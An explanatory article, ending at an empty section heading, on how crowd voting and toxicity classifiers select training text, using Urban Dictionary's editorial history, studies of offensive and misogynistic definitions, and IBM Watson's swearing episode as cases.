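# Crowd voting and toxicity filters as ways of selecting training text: Urban Dictionary, IBM Watson and language-model corpora

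## How text is selected for a language model, and what a filter has to do

Crowd voting and toxicity filtering are two ways to select texts written by the public for a collection. In crowd voting, readers approve, reject or rank each text. In toxicity filtering, a program scores each text by how likely readers are to find it offensive, and its operator discards the texts that score too high. Developers of language models rely on both because most of the text their models learn from was written by strangers on the internet.

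Urban Dictionary is an online slang dictionary that Aaron Peckham founded in 1999. For years, its volunteers voted to publish or reject each new definition. In an early case of an AI system using text selected by votes, IBM gave the dictionary to Watson, its question-answering system, then removed it after Watson answered researchers with swear words. The case raises the questions of whether voting removes or preserves offensive material, and how the selected text affects a language model trained on it.

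### The pretraining corpus

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, adjusting it to improve its predictions. They measure the size of a corpus in tokens. Later stages of training teach the model to follow instructions.

Most training text for language models comes from the web, and much of that from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages, with another 3 to 5 billion added each month. *SwaFlow* (2026) reports 6.35 trillion tokens in Dolma 3 Mix, an openly published corpus. Common Crawl makes up about 76% of its weight, and most of the rest is scientific papers and program code. Some developers use much more text.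 *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens.

Raw web text is mostly useless for any one model because it is full of menus, error messages, repeated spam and languages that the developers do not want. *FLUX* (2026) reports that, in one sample of Common Crawl, the language check alone removed 81% of the tokens, and under 9% survived the whole pipeline. A list of banned web domains, meant to keep out objectionable sites, removed only about 12,000 documents, compared with 156 million that failed the language check.

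It is less certain than it once was that filtering improves a model's performance. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied standard filters to a Common Crawl sample of about 670 million tokens. RefinedWeb kept 13% of the text, and the stricter DCLM-Baseline kept 2.1%. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million or more adjustable parameters, if trained long enough, did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of five filtered versions. For the full archive, they estimate that leaving the text unfiltered could become the best choice at around 10^30 arithmetic operations of training.

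That result concerns only how well a model predicts text. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an earlier open corpus, gives the other reason for filtering, which is to make a model less likely to produce toxic text.

### Votes and scores

Albalak and colleagues break every selection method into two parts. The first is a function that gives each text a number, such as its length or its likeness to a Wikipedia article. The second is a rule that turns the number into a decision, usually with a threshold, such as keeping pages that score above 0.9. A quality classifier is a program that scores texts by how closely they resemble texts chosen as good examples. A count of readers' votes can also serve as the number.

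An acceptance vote decides whether a text appears. Urban Dictionary's volunteers cast acceptance votes when they chose between "Add It!" and "Keep Out!" for a new submission. A ranking vote is an up or down vote on a text that is already public, and it changes the text's position without removing it. Today, according to Urban Dictionary's page for advertisers, *Choose the content tiers your ads run on*, staff enforce published rules on submissions, and readers' votes set the order of the definitions for each word.

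The order of definitions on Urban Dictionary matters a great deal to people looking up a word, since many never read past the first, but it makes no difference to someone copying the whole site. Nguyen, McGillivray and Yasseri (2017) collected 2.66 million entries in July 2016, including the lowest-ranked, for *Emo, Love, and God*, a study of the site's contents. A ranking vote affects what goes into a corpus only if the collector adds a vote threshold, a minimum score below which texts are excluded.

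It is also hard to say what a vote measures. Nguyen and colleagues found no clear guidelines on Urban Dictionary for what makes a good definition. Voters might reward an entry for being funny, informative or in line with their own opinions, and might or might not punish it for being offensive. Entries with more up votes also tended to have more down votes, which the researchers took as a sign that votes partly reflect how many people have seen an entry. Votes can also be manipulated. Urban Dictionary (2025) announced in a blog post that voting on definitions was back after a suspension of several months, with checks to keep out bots.

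Albalak and colleagues describe several kinds of program for the narrower task of finding offensive text. Some reject pages by web address. Others discard any page that contains a word on a fixed list, called a blocklist. A rarer method trains a small language model only on harmful text and treats a page as harmful if the model can predict it easily. The last method, the toxicity classifier, is the closest to a vote.

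A toxicity classifier is a model trained on human labels to give text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. The best-known scores come from Perspective API, a free service by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The score is meant as a likelihood, so a high score need not mean severe abuse. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub thread about the open classifier Detoxify, gives "You are an idiot" a score of 0.8 and explains that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) rejects this reading. It points out that Jigsaw scaled the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic, so a score matches neither the real frequency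 of toxic text nor the level of agreement among readers. The service also ignores a text's context and scores only its first 501 characters. Researchers use a threshold, often 0.7, to decide which scores count as toxic, and they often don't report the threshold they chose. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

The threshold can depend on how much text developers are willing to lose. Dolma's developers tested one cutoff that removed text with any toxicity score above zero, and another that they set high to avoid losing too much of the corpus. Developers can also set text aside without deleting it. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus of 320 billion tokens in which every document has a toxicity score. Its developers moved the high-scoring documents into a separate subset that other researchers can study.

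### What counts as offensive

"Offensive" covers at least three things that a filter may treat differently: profanity, insults and hatred of a group. The *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021* (2021), a report on a competition in detecting abusive posts, gives each its own label. Profane posts contain swearing or obscenity but no abuse. Offensive posts, in the competition's narrower sense, degrade or insult an individual. Hateful posts attribute a fault to people because they belong to a group, as in the report's example, "all poor people are stupid".

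That example contains no swear word. A blocklist of obscenities would let it through but stop a cheerful "holy shit, you passed". Classifiers have a related weakness because swearing and abuse often occur together in their training examples. *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech* (2018) notes that classifiers often depend on profanity to recognise hate speech, although people also swear in friendly conversation. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) criticised many studies for treating hate speech and offensive language as the same thing. Perspective offers separate scores for insults, profanity and attacks on identity, but Hartmann and colleagues found that most later work uses only the general toxicity score.

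The distinction between using an offensive word and mentioning it also applies to all three. Using the word means insulting someone with it, while mentioning it means talking about the word, as a linguist, a court report or a dictionary does. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on pairs of texts, each made up of a hateful statement and a reply that repeated some of its language to reject it. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the hateful statements, each give or take about eight percentage points. Its insult score flagged only 4% of the replies but missed 61% of the hateful statements. GPT-4, the best model in the test, still flagged 9% of the replies.

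The distinction is central for a dictionary because an entry on a slur has to mention the slur. Peckham's 2011 rules for Urban Dictionary allowed racial and sexual slurs but not racist or sexist entries. The word and its definition can each be offensive or inoffensive, which gives four types of entry. The quoted examples here are from Nguyen and colleagues, and the entry on an ethnic slur is made up.

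| | Inoffensive definition | Offensive definition |
|---|---|---|
| **Inoffensive word** | "loml", explained as an acronym of "Love of My Life" | women, defined as "The root of all evil" |
| **Offensive word** | "asshole", a person with "no concept of boundaries, respect or common decency" | an ethnic slur, explained by repeating the abuse |

A blocklist checks only the words, so it would discard the neutral definition of "asshole" and keep the entry on women, which contains nothing obscene. Detoxify would probably also misjudge the neutral definition, since according to its documentation, as quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, profanity scores as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". A human voter can in principle tell the two entries apart, but may not do so or may not care about the difference.

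People also disagree about what is offensive. Nguyen and colleagues first asked paid online workers to label the level and type of offensiveness of single definitions. Neutral definitions of rude words and rude definitions of neutral words confused the workers, who also had different thresholds for taking offence. The researchers then asked five workers to rank three definitions of the same word from most to least offensive. Agreement was better, averaging 0.51 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It rose to 0.71 when the researchers left out words for which a worker had called the definitions equal.

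Under the ranking method, one of each word's three definitions is always ranked the most offensive, even when all three are mild, so the rankings cannot measure how much of the dictionary is offensive.

### How a filter changes the offensive share

The offensive share of a collection is the fraction of its texts that readers would judge offensive, under a stated definition. Call the share before filtering p. Let a be the acceptance rate of offensive texts, and b the acceptance rate of all the others. Of the original collection, a fraction p·a is offensive and gets through, and a fraction (1 − p)·b is inoffensive and gets through. The offensive share afterwards is the first of these divided by their sum:

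p' = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose 1,000 people each submit a definition to a dictionary, 100 of the definitions are offensive (p = 10%), and volunteers reject about two thirds of all submissions. Vice's *How Urban Dictionary Became a Cesspool for Racists and Misogynists* repeats that rejection rate for Urban Dictionary from a 2013 New York Times story. The other numbers in this example are invented.

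| Voters' attitude to offensive texts | a | b | Published | Offensive among them | p' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter than with other texts | 20% | 35% | 335 | 20 | 6% |
| The same as with other texts | 33.3% | 33.3% | 333 | 33 | 10% |
| More lenient than with other texts | 50% | 31.5% | about 334 | 50 | 15% |

The volunteers throw out the same amount each time, and the offensive share falls, stays put or rises by half. A high rejection rate therefore says nothing by itself about whether a vote cleans a collection. Rearranging the formula shows why:

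p' / (1 − p') = (a / b) × p / (1 − p)

The effect of the volunteers' choices on the proportion of offensive entries depends only on the ratio of the two acceptance rates. If they accepted half as many entries of each kind, halving both a and b, the dictionary would be half as long but have the same proportion of offensive entries.

The number of offensive definitions in a collection is different from their share of it. Even the lenient voters cut the number from 100 to 50, and a reader who comes across one of these definitions may care about that number. But when a model trains on a fixed quantity of text from the collection, the amount of offensive text it trains on is proportional to the share.

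The formula also applies to a program. A collection of 1,000 texts as difficult as those in the test by Gligorić and colleagues might contain 100 hateful texts and 900 replies arguing against hatred. At Perspective's error rates in that test, filtering by its toxicity score would let through 37% of the hateful texts and 80% of the replies. The hateful share would drop from 10% to about 5%, which is a better result than the strict volunteers achieve, and the filter would discard only about a quarter of the texts. But about 180 of the 243 discarded texts would be replies arguing against hatred, and the offensive share does not measure that loss.

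Measurements on real web text suggest the same conclusion as the invented example. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) estimates that 4.1% of pages in Common Crawl are toxic, compared with 2.11% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, two corpora filtered from Common Crawl. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran raw pages that had passed a language check through both sets of filters, and 46.8% survived C4's while 33.2% survived FineWeb's. The two papers used different samples, so the comparison is loose, but FineWeb's filters discarded more pages and its toxic share is still nearly twice C4's. If the raw pages behind the three estimates were alike, the ratio a/b would be about 0.5 for C4 and 0.95 for FineWeb, which means that a toxic page was almost as likely as any other to get into FineWeb.

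## Urban Dictionary: what the volunteers' votes let through

Applying the formula to Urban Dictionary requires two acceptance rates, one for offensive submissions and one for all others. Nobody has published either, and researchers have studied only accepted definitions. The evidence on the votes is therefore indirect and comes from press reports on how people voted, Peckham's rules for voters, and two large studies of the published dictionary.

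### How a definition got in

In the early 2010s, new definitions went into a queue, where visitors chose "publish" or "don't publish" for each one. By 2017, according to Vice, the options were "Add It!", "Keep Out!" and "I Can't Decide". Vice also pointed out that the site called these visitors volunteer editors although they did no editing. Becoming an editor took one click. Leslie Kaufman, who wrote about the site for the New York Times in May 2013, said in a radio interview carried by KAZU (2013) that a contributor needed only five editors to accept a word.

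According to her article, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *To get the word on the street, lawyers and judges go online*, contributors sent in about 30,000 definitions a month, and about 7,000 people a month voted on them. A definition needed at least five votes in favour, but Peckham estimated that about two thirds of submissions failed.

A later count supports his estimate. The article put the dictionary at roughly 2.3 million published definitions, and Nguyen and colleagues found 2.66 million when they copied the site 38 months later. The dictionary therefore grew by about 9,500 definitions a month, a little under a third of 30,000. The match could be partly luck, since the number of submissions may have changed and the site also deleted some entries. But his estimate would also explain why Vice and others say the site had over seven million definitions by 2014, far more than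 Nguyen and colleagues found two years later. Seven million is probably the number of submissions, a third of which is about 2.3 million.

Kaufman doesn't explain in either account how votes against a definition counted, which could matter a great deal for offensive entries. Suppose that 20 volunteers see a submission and each has a 25% chance of approving it. If five approvals are enough, however the others vote, the submission has a 59% chance of getting in. If it needs a majority of the 20, the chance is 0.4%. Requiring only a fixed number of approvals helps any entry that a minority likes, even if most volunteers who see it would reject it.

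Contributors could also resubmit a rejected definition. In 2013, a writer for The Varsity, the University of Toronto's student newspaper, described submitting definitions and voting on other people's. After a first attempt to publish "snooty call", the writer's editor suggested trying again, and the two adjusted the definition. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance, a contributor who tried three times would succeed about 70% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because the same bad joke tends to fail for the same reasons, but persistence must have helped some people.

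### The editors' rules

Link-Up Digital's *Urban Dictionary*, an article from around the time the site counted its six-millionth definition, reports that a board of 600 volunteers reviewed submissions without definitive guidelines. The same paragraph lists content that the site prohibited, including racial and sexual slurs, which suggests that the editors had some criteria, contrary to a common claim.

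The editors did have written rules. Know Your Meme's *Urban Dictionary*, an entry in an encyclopedia of internet culture, lists ten of them. The ones that bear on offensive text are:

- Publish racial and sexual slurs, but reject racist and sexist entries.
- Publish opinions.
- Publish jokes.
- Ignore swearing.
- Reject sexual violence.

Editors also had to reject nonsense and, under the last rule, publish an entry if it looked plausible. Peckham gave the Guardian several of the same rules in 2011, including the one on slurs. Link-Up Digital's version, which prohibits slurs, is nearly the opposite of that rule and probably a misunderstanding of it. The original rule allowed entries to mention slurs but not to use them, the distinction drawn in the previous section.

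Editors could use these ten rules as a standard, but Vice describes them as something editors were "asked to consider". Each vote recorded a choice without a reason, and none of the published accounts describes anyone checking votes against the rules or dismissing an editor who ignored them. An editor's vote counted the same whether or not they had read the rules.

The rules could also conflict. A sexist joke and a racist opinion both fail the first rule on the list above, but the joke passes the third and the opinion passes the second. Know Your Meme's list gives no order of priority, so a well-meaning editor could publish either. Vice objected that the line between a sexual slur and a sexist entry was unclear in practice, and compared two entries for "skank". One explained that the word was derogatory and described what it implies about a woman. The other defined it as "Kim Kardashian"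 and added an abusive example sentence.

Volunteers let through some entries that plainly broke the rules. Smith's *Urban dictionary* (2011), a linguistic anthropologist's article on the site, quotes an entry for "kldjvladlawkvdlkawvlkdalks" that treats the letters as standing for a string of unrelated words, a clear breach of the rule against nonsense. But published entries alone can't show how well the rules worked overall. If volunteers rejected nine tenths of the nonsense, a researcher could still find plenty of examples in the remaining tenth.

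### What people voted for

According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser article, Peckham said the site's unpublished analyses showed that "funny" was the most common reason people gave for voting for posts. "Posts" could mean submissions, published definitions or both, and people may misreport their own reasons. Still, the finding fits what others saw. The Varsity's writer found two kinds of entry getting in, the extremely silly and the clever but ultimately stupid. The second included "Farte Blanche", meaning permission to fart freely. The linguist Arnold Zwicky noted that even some highly ranked definitions were obviously jokes (Zwicky, in *Crowdsourced lexicography*).

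Peckham saw this as a strength. In an interview that Smith quotes, he called the entries "funny, honest and genuine". Jesse Sheidlower of the Oxford English Dictionary objected in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that a popular definition is not necessarily accurate, since people may vote for it because it made them laugh or a friend wrote it.

Voting for what is funny would have raised the share of offensive text if the volunteers found insulting submissions funnier than the rest, and lowered it if they found most of the insults lame. Peckham described the site's audience as mostly male and aged 15 to 24, and The New Republic, in a critical 2017 article, blamed this audience for the state of the dictionary. That is plausible, but an audience's age and sex are weak evidence of how its members voted on any particular kind of entry.

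### How readers ranked offensive definitions

The second stage left more evidence. Any reader could vote a published definition up or down, and by Smith's count readers did so 88 million times in the site's first decade. They had even less guidance than the editors, whose rules covered only what to publish.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether these votes pushed offensive definitions down, using a copy of the site that covered December 1999 to July 2016. They grouped words by their number of definitions and sampled up to 200 words from each group, because most words on Urban Dictionary have only one definition and a simple random sample would have consisted mainly of obscure words with nothing to compare. For each word they took the two definitions with the highest scores (up votes minus down votes) and a third at random from the rest. This gave them 3,966 definitions of 1,322 words. Five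 paid workers then ranked each word's three definitions by offensiveness.

The researchers turned the ranks into a score from 1 (least offensive of the three) to 3 (most offensive). If votes were unrelated to offensiveness, all three groups would average about 2. The main comparison excluded names of people and places, and definitions that only gave an opinion, leaving 2,991 definitions. The last column of the table converts each average into the percentage of comparisons in which workers found a definition more offensive than another of the word's three definitions.

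| Position by readers' votes | Average offensiveness (1 to 3) | Workers knew the meaning | More offensive than the other definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.950 | 20.1% | 47.5% |
| Second | 1.966 | 19.3% | 48.3% |
| Random | 2.107 | 13.9% | 55.4% |

A definition's score is 1 plus the number of the other two definitions it beats. A score of 2.107 therefore means it beat 1.107 of the two on average, or 55.4%.

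Readers favoured less offensive definitions, but only slightly. The random definitions differed significantly from the other two groups (p < 0.001), while the top and second definitions hardly differed from each other. The result was similar when the researchers put the opinions and names back in.

The table also suggests that readers might have been voting for familiar meanings, with mildness as a side effect. Workers were more likely to know the meanings given in top definitions, and they tended to rank familiar meanings as less offensive. To separate the effects of offensiveness and familiarity, the researchers fitted an ordinal regression, a model that predicts which of the three positions a definition holds from several characteristics at once. After the model allowed for familiarity and formality, more offensive definitions still tended to sit lower, with a coefficient of 0.335 and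 a standard error of 0.059. In the usual form of this model, one extra point on the three-point offensiveness scale raises the odds of a lower position by about 40%. Familiarity had a coefficient of −0.255, so a familiar meaning lowers those odds by about 23%. Formality made no clear difference.

The model predicts very little despite the 40% change in the odds. Its log-likelihood, a measure of fit on which numbers closer to zero are better, was −3,262. Giving every definition an equal chance of each position would score about −3,286, which is less than 1% worse. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that offensiveness plays only a small role in the votes. Their abstract puts more emphasis on the finding that highly offensive content tends to receive lower scores, and someone who read only the abstract could easily think that voting had dealt with the problem.

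Some features of the study's design probably make the effect look smaller than it is. For 326 of the 1,322 words, most workers said that none of the three definitions was offensive. Readers had no offensive definition to vote down for those words, so including them reduces the average effect. The third definition was chosen at random instead of being the lowest-ranked, so the study did not compare the top of the page with the bottom. Readers may also react strongly to the worst definitions and ignore mildly offensive ones, and the averages would combine the two.

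More importantly, the snapshot left out every submission that the volunteers rejected, so the effect of the acceptance vote itself remains unmeasured. That vote may have already removed the most hateful submissions, leaving readers with less to vote down, or it may have let nearly all of them in.

### How much misogyny got through

*Urban Dictionary's growing lexicon of misogyny*, an article by Ging, Lynn and Rosati for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, summarises their study of misogyny on the site, which they published in full as *Neologising misogyny*. They first ran a machine-learning program over the entire dictionary for 1999 to 2016, and it classed 9.53% of the data as misogynistic. If their data matched the 2.66 million definitions that Nguyen and colleagues collected for the same years, that would be about 250,000 definitions.

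The researchers also read a smaller sample themselves. They took the top 30 trending words in each month from September 2017 to April 2018, a total of 240 words with 2,899 definitions. On average, 14.2% of the definitions were misogynistic. The share rose to 30.4% among the 776 definitions of words related to sex or gender. They found no examples of contempt for men.

By a rough estimate, 8% of the definitions of trending words unrelated to sex or gender were also misogynistic. This assumes that the 14.2% applies to all 2,899 definitions together. In that case, about 410 were misogynistic, and about 235 of those defined a word to do with sex or gender, which leaves roughly 175 among the remaining 2,100 or so.

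Both the 9.53% and the 14.2% put misogyny well above a few stray entries, but they are separate estimates and do not show an increase over time. The first is a program's count for all words over 16 years, and the second is a human count for popular words over eight months. Those popular words had about 12 definitions each, compared with a site-wide average of 1.6, and words that attract many contributors may attract more abuse. A program can also miss misogyny that a person would notice, or flag a definition that only mentions it.

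Ging and colleagues found that sexual violence against women was the most common theme among the words on sex and gender. Many entries were made-up terms, not in wide use, for degrading sexual acts, which the researchers traced largely to misogynistic pornography. The site's guidelines banned made-up violent sexual acts, and the editors' rules told them to reject sexual violence. These entries are the most damaging evidence that the rules went unenforced, because they were common and, unlike sexist jokes, which fell under two conflicting rules, an entry about punching a woman during sex was clearly banned.

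### Why the ranking does not protect a crawl

Nguyen and colleagues looked at the order of the definitions under a word and found that readers vote against offensive ones. Ging and colleagues looked at the proportion of all definitions that were misogynistic and found a great many. The two findings are compatible, because even if readers had voted every misogynistic definition to the bottom of its page, the program would still have classified 9.53% of all definitions as misogynistic.

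Peckham's case for ranking assumed a human reader. People can tell "not to put too much faith" in a very unpopular definition, he said in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. They can take its position on the page and its vote counts as a warning. A crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, copies every definition on the page, whatever its votes. Nguyen and colleagues went through the site's alphabetical lists, followed every "next" link and collected all the definitions of each word. They avoided the site's interface for programmers because it returned at most ten definitions per word, and "emo" had 1,204.

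When a developer turns such pages into plain text for a pretraining corpus, a definition at the bottom supplies as many words as an equally long one at the top. The vote counts may survive as stray numbers, but training does not give less weight to entries with bad scores. Most words have only one definition, so their entries are not ranked at all.

A developer could use the vote counts to keep only definitions above a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that this would slightly lower the share of offensive definitions, but they apply only when comparing definitions of the same word. A threshold applies across the whole site, where some words attract far more votes than others. Ging and colleagues found that the definitions with the most up votes were mostly for established words such as "sex", "feminist" and "slut". A high threshold would favour these words, and the researchers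 found the most misogyny among words to do with sex and gender.

The two effects can pull in opposite directions, as an invented example with two words shows.

| Word | Definition | Net votes | Kept at a threshold of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular sexual word | Inoffensive | 1,000 | Yes |
| Popular sexual word | Offensive | 900 | Yes |
| Popular sexual word | Offensive | 800 | Yes |
| Obscure word | Inoffensive | 60 | No |
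| Obscure word | Inoffensive | 50 | No |
| Obscure word | Offensive | 40 | No |

Readers ranked the inoffensive definitions first under both words. But the threshold raises the offensive share from three of six definitions to two of three, because it removes every definition of the obscure word. Nobody appears to have tested which effect is stronger on the real site.

Most votes are positive, so a low threshold, such as more up votes than down votes, would probably exclude few definitions. In *On Reverse Dracula and Picky Bites*, an introduction to the site for linguists, Walczak examined 150 entries written between 2004 and 2023. They averaged 171 votes each, and 83% of the votes were thumbs up. That share may be lower across the whole site, because she drew her sample partly from the words of the day, which are probably better liked than most entries.

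The order of definitions matters more for a program that looks up one word at a time. In June 2026, Urban Dictionary announced a connection that lets AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT look up unfamiliar words on the site. An assistant that used only the top definition would benefit from voters' mild preference for less offensive ones, but for some words it would repeat the most offensive definition on the page because voters had ranked it first.

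### Peckham's defence and the critics

Peckham defended the site's openness by arguing that people need to be able to look up offensive words. He told the Guardian in 2011, in an interview quoted by Vice, that taking a word out of the dictionary as if it did not exist helps no one. He remembered being frustrated at 12 when he searched a dictionary for such words and could not find them. Lindsay Rose Russell, a scholar of English, gave this view some support when she told Vice that older dictionaries were often squeamish about sex, and that some of the first to include sexual terms defined them in Latin, which was no use to readers who didn't know it.

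The critics mostly objected to offensive definitions of ordinary words and names. The New Republic pointed to the second-highest definition of Serena Williams, which called her an ape, and to a definition of racism that read "Pure Bullshit". Vice quoted the fifth definition of "women", which said they lie to men and steal their money. Peckham's argument is a good one for keeping an entry on a slur, but it gives no reason to keep an abusive definition of an ordinary word, because removing that definition would not deny that the word exists.

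According to a 2014 New York Times profile quoted in The New Republic, he rarely took down offensive words unless they targeted a specific person or exposed private information, and he said that "really racist or sexist" definitions were rare. Ging and colleagues' estimate is hard to reconcile with his claim about sexism, unless he meant "really" to exclude most of the definitions they counted.

The critics' examples cannot show how common racist definitions are, because a journalist who searches millions of definitions for racist ones will find some. The positions of these definitions on the page are more informative. Readers preferred a definition in second place to nearly all the others, so the voting promoted it.

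The clearest case is the word "Aboriginal". In 2018, after an online campaign, the site deleted dozens of definitions of the word. According to Junkee's *Urban Dictionary Has Deleted Its Racist Definitions Of “Aboriginal”*, the first three pages had consisted entirely of racist abuse. The top-rated definition, which called Aboriginal people filthy and claimed that they abused drugs and did not work, dated from 2010, so readers had had about eight years to vote it down. A crawler that kept only the first page for each word would have collected only racist abuse for this one.

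This is compatible with the average that Nguyen and colleagues found, since voters can slightly prefer milder definitions across 1,322 words and still prefer harsher ones for some of them. The people who vote on a word are those who look it up, and for a word that names a minority, they may include many who came to enjoy the insults. Members of the minority are almost certain to be outnumbered. Experiments on other sites have found that people tend to follow earlier votes, which could help an early abusive entry stay on top.

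### From volunteers to staff

Pressure on the site grew in 2020, this time through its advertisers. In June, the British charity Campaign Against Antisemitism (2020) reported in *Success for CAA* that several companies had withdrawn their advertising after it contacted them about antisemitic entries. The charity cited research by one of its volunteers, Daniel Allington of King's College London, who found that white supremacists appeared to have written many of the site's entries. Urban Dictionary removed the page at the centre of the complaint.

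In July 2020, Peckham addressed hate speech in a post called *Rethinking the Dictionary*. In the post, which Walczak quotes, he wrote that he had started the site to "subvert the authority of the traditional dictionary" and that people had written over 12 million definitions.

In August, Campaign Against Antisemitism's *Urban Dictionary removes antisemitic definitions of “anti-Zionism” after campaign by CAA* (2020) reported that the site had deleted several definitions, but that users had already posted a new offensive one, along with another for "Zionism". The Jerusalem Post's coverage suggested that the site might lack the means to police its definitions. When anyone can submit a replacement within minutes, deleting a bad entry helps only if new entries are screened before they are published.

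Urban Dictionary's content guidelines, updated in 2021, still allow people to define offensive words, on the grounds that people use them and others may want to know what they mean. But they forbid using a definition to harass, discriminate or incite violence. This is in substance the old rule about slurs and racist entries, though who applies it has changed.

Urban Dictionary's employees now check each submission before it goes live and can remove entries later, according to the site's page for advertisers. They enforce rules against attacks on private individuals, hatred or threats against groups, content that endangers safety, and spam or nonsense. A program separately scores the published definitions so that advertisers can avoid the worst pages.

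The date when the volunteers' acceptance vote ended is uncertain. Vice described the vote as current in 2017, and Ging and colleagues wrote about volunteer editors in the present tense in 2019. Walczak, who used the site in June 2024, described moderation, user reports and votes on published entries, but no vote on submissions. The change therefore probably came between late 2019 and mid-2024. The events of 2020 make that year plausible, but it is only a guess.

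Urban Dictionary suspended its ranking vote in 2025. In a November 23 post on the site's blog, Peckham explained that the system, which he had used since 1999, had become increasingly vulnerable to manipulation. He brought it back after users complained that the site's democracy could not function without it, though new checks against bots make voting a little slower.

Those checks deal with fake votes, so they don't affect a racist definition that real people like, and Peckham's post does not suggest that bots had put the abuse there. Bots do make the scores less reliable for selecting text, since an unknown number of the votes cast before the suspension did not reflect readers' opinions.

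The staff checks have a similar limit, because they apply to new submissions before publication. A definition that five volunteers approved in 2010 stays on the site until someone reports it or an employee finds it. A copy of Urban Dictionary made now would mix staff-checked entries with those that remain from the millions that volunteers approved.

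## IBM Watson: what happened when it was given Urban Dictionary

IBM tried Urban Dictionary as a source for Watson in about 2011, when volunteers still decided which definitions the site published. The rules required them to ignore swearing, so even careful voting would have left plenty of it in any copy of the dictionary. Almost everything known about what Watson did with the dictionary comes from one short magazine article.

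### What Fortune reported

Lev-Ram (2013), in *Teaching IBM’s Watson the meaning of ‘OMG’*, profiled the IBM research scientist Eric Brown for Fortune. Brown's job was to get a computer to hold a natural conversation, and slang made this especially hard. About two years earlier, he had tried to teach Watson the contents of Urban Dictionary, which explained terms such as "OMG" and "hot mess". But Watson could not tell polite language from profanity, and in tests it used the word "bullshit" in an answer to a researcher. Brown's team of 35 eventually built a filter to stop the swearing and removed the dictionary from Watson's memory.

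The article covers the episode in three short paragraphs. It quotes Brown only on how ambiguous human communication is, so the details about swearing are Lev-Ram's paraphrase, presumably of what Brown said in the interview. IBM appears never to have published its own account, so it is unclear what the researcher had asked, how much of the dictionary the team had loaded, or how often Watson swore.

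The source of the word is also uncertain. Just before describing the answer, Lev-Ram writes that Watson had picked up bad habits from Wikipedia too, and doesn't say whether "bullshit" came from there or from Urban Dictionary. It could have come from either, since Wikipedia has an article called "Bullshit" and Watson often used article titles as answers.

Other outlets retold the story with details that are not in Fortune. Vice's *IBM accidentally taught Watson a bunch of bad words* gave Watson's entire reply as "Bullshit". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Urban Dictionary turned IBM's talking computer into a potty mouth* joked that Watson ended every answer with a different swear word, and credited The Atlantic for the story. New Statesman's *The day Watson the super computer learned to swear* (2013) added that the team couldn't get Watson to stop swearing, and called Brown "Ed". According to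 ABC News' *'Watson' Needed Filter for Computer Curser Problem*, the slang was meant to make Watson seem more human when it played against quiz contestants. That is possible, since Watson's televised quiz match was in early 2011, but Lev-Ram doesn't connect the slang to the match.

Fox News' *Smart or smart ass* confused Watson with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Like Vice, it reported that IBM had removed the dictionary but didn't mention the filter. ABC News reported the filter but not the removal. These omissions matter more than the jokes because removing the dictionary and adding a filter have different effects.

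### How Watson found an answer

Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers and chose the one with the most support, whereas today's language models compose answers by predicting the next word. David Ferrucci, who led the project, explained in Aventine's podcast episode *And the winner is…Watson!* that his team had turned an open-ended question into a multiple-choice one.

IBM built Watson to play Jeopardy!, an American quiz show whose clues are statements. One sample clue in *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) asks for an archaic term that can mean either an annoying child or a rogue. The answer is "rapscallion".

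Watson began with question analysis, parsing the clue and looking for a word that showed what type of answer it needed, which here would be "term". It could also split a clue into parts. No single sentence in its sources was likely to give both meanings of "rapscallion", so Watson could search for each meaning separately and look for an answer that fit both.

Watson then ran several search engines over its stored documents and extracted several hundred candidate answers. From an encyclopedia article or a dictionary entry, it often took the title as the candidate, because if the text matched the clue, the title was probably the answer. In *Textual resource acquisition and engineering*, Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues checked 3,500 random Jeopardy! questions and found that all but 4.53% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles.

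A quick scoring step, called soft filtering, then cut the list to roughly 100 candidates. One of its tests estimated how likely a candidate was to be the right type of thing, so a river would score badly if the clue asked for a city.

Watson searched again for evidence about each remaining candidate answer, and more than 50 scoring programs assessed the results. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974. A stored passage stated that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A program that counted matching words would score "Ford" and "Nixon" almost equally. Another program compared the grammar of the clue and the passage, and gave Nixon a higher score because he was the one pardoned.

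Finally, Watson merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and ranked the candidates. A model trained on past questions with known answers combined the scores into a confidence for each candidate. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, confidence rose when more of the algorithms independently reached the same answer. Watson pressed the buzzer if its confidence was high enough.

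Watson could answer with a swear word without making an error at any of these steps. Suppose a researcher asked for a slang term for insincere talk. "Bullshit" is the right type of answer, it is the title of entries whose text matches the question, and many passages support it, so Watson would have been right to rank it highly. The researcher's actual question may have been nothing like this.

### Why the tests did not catch it

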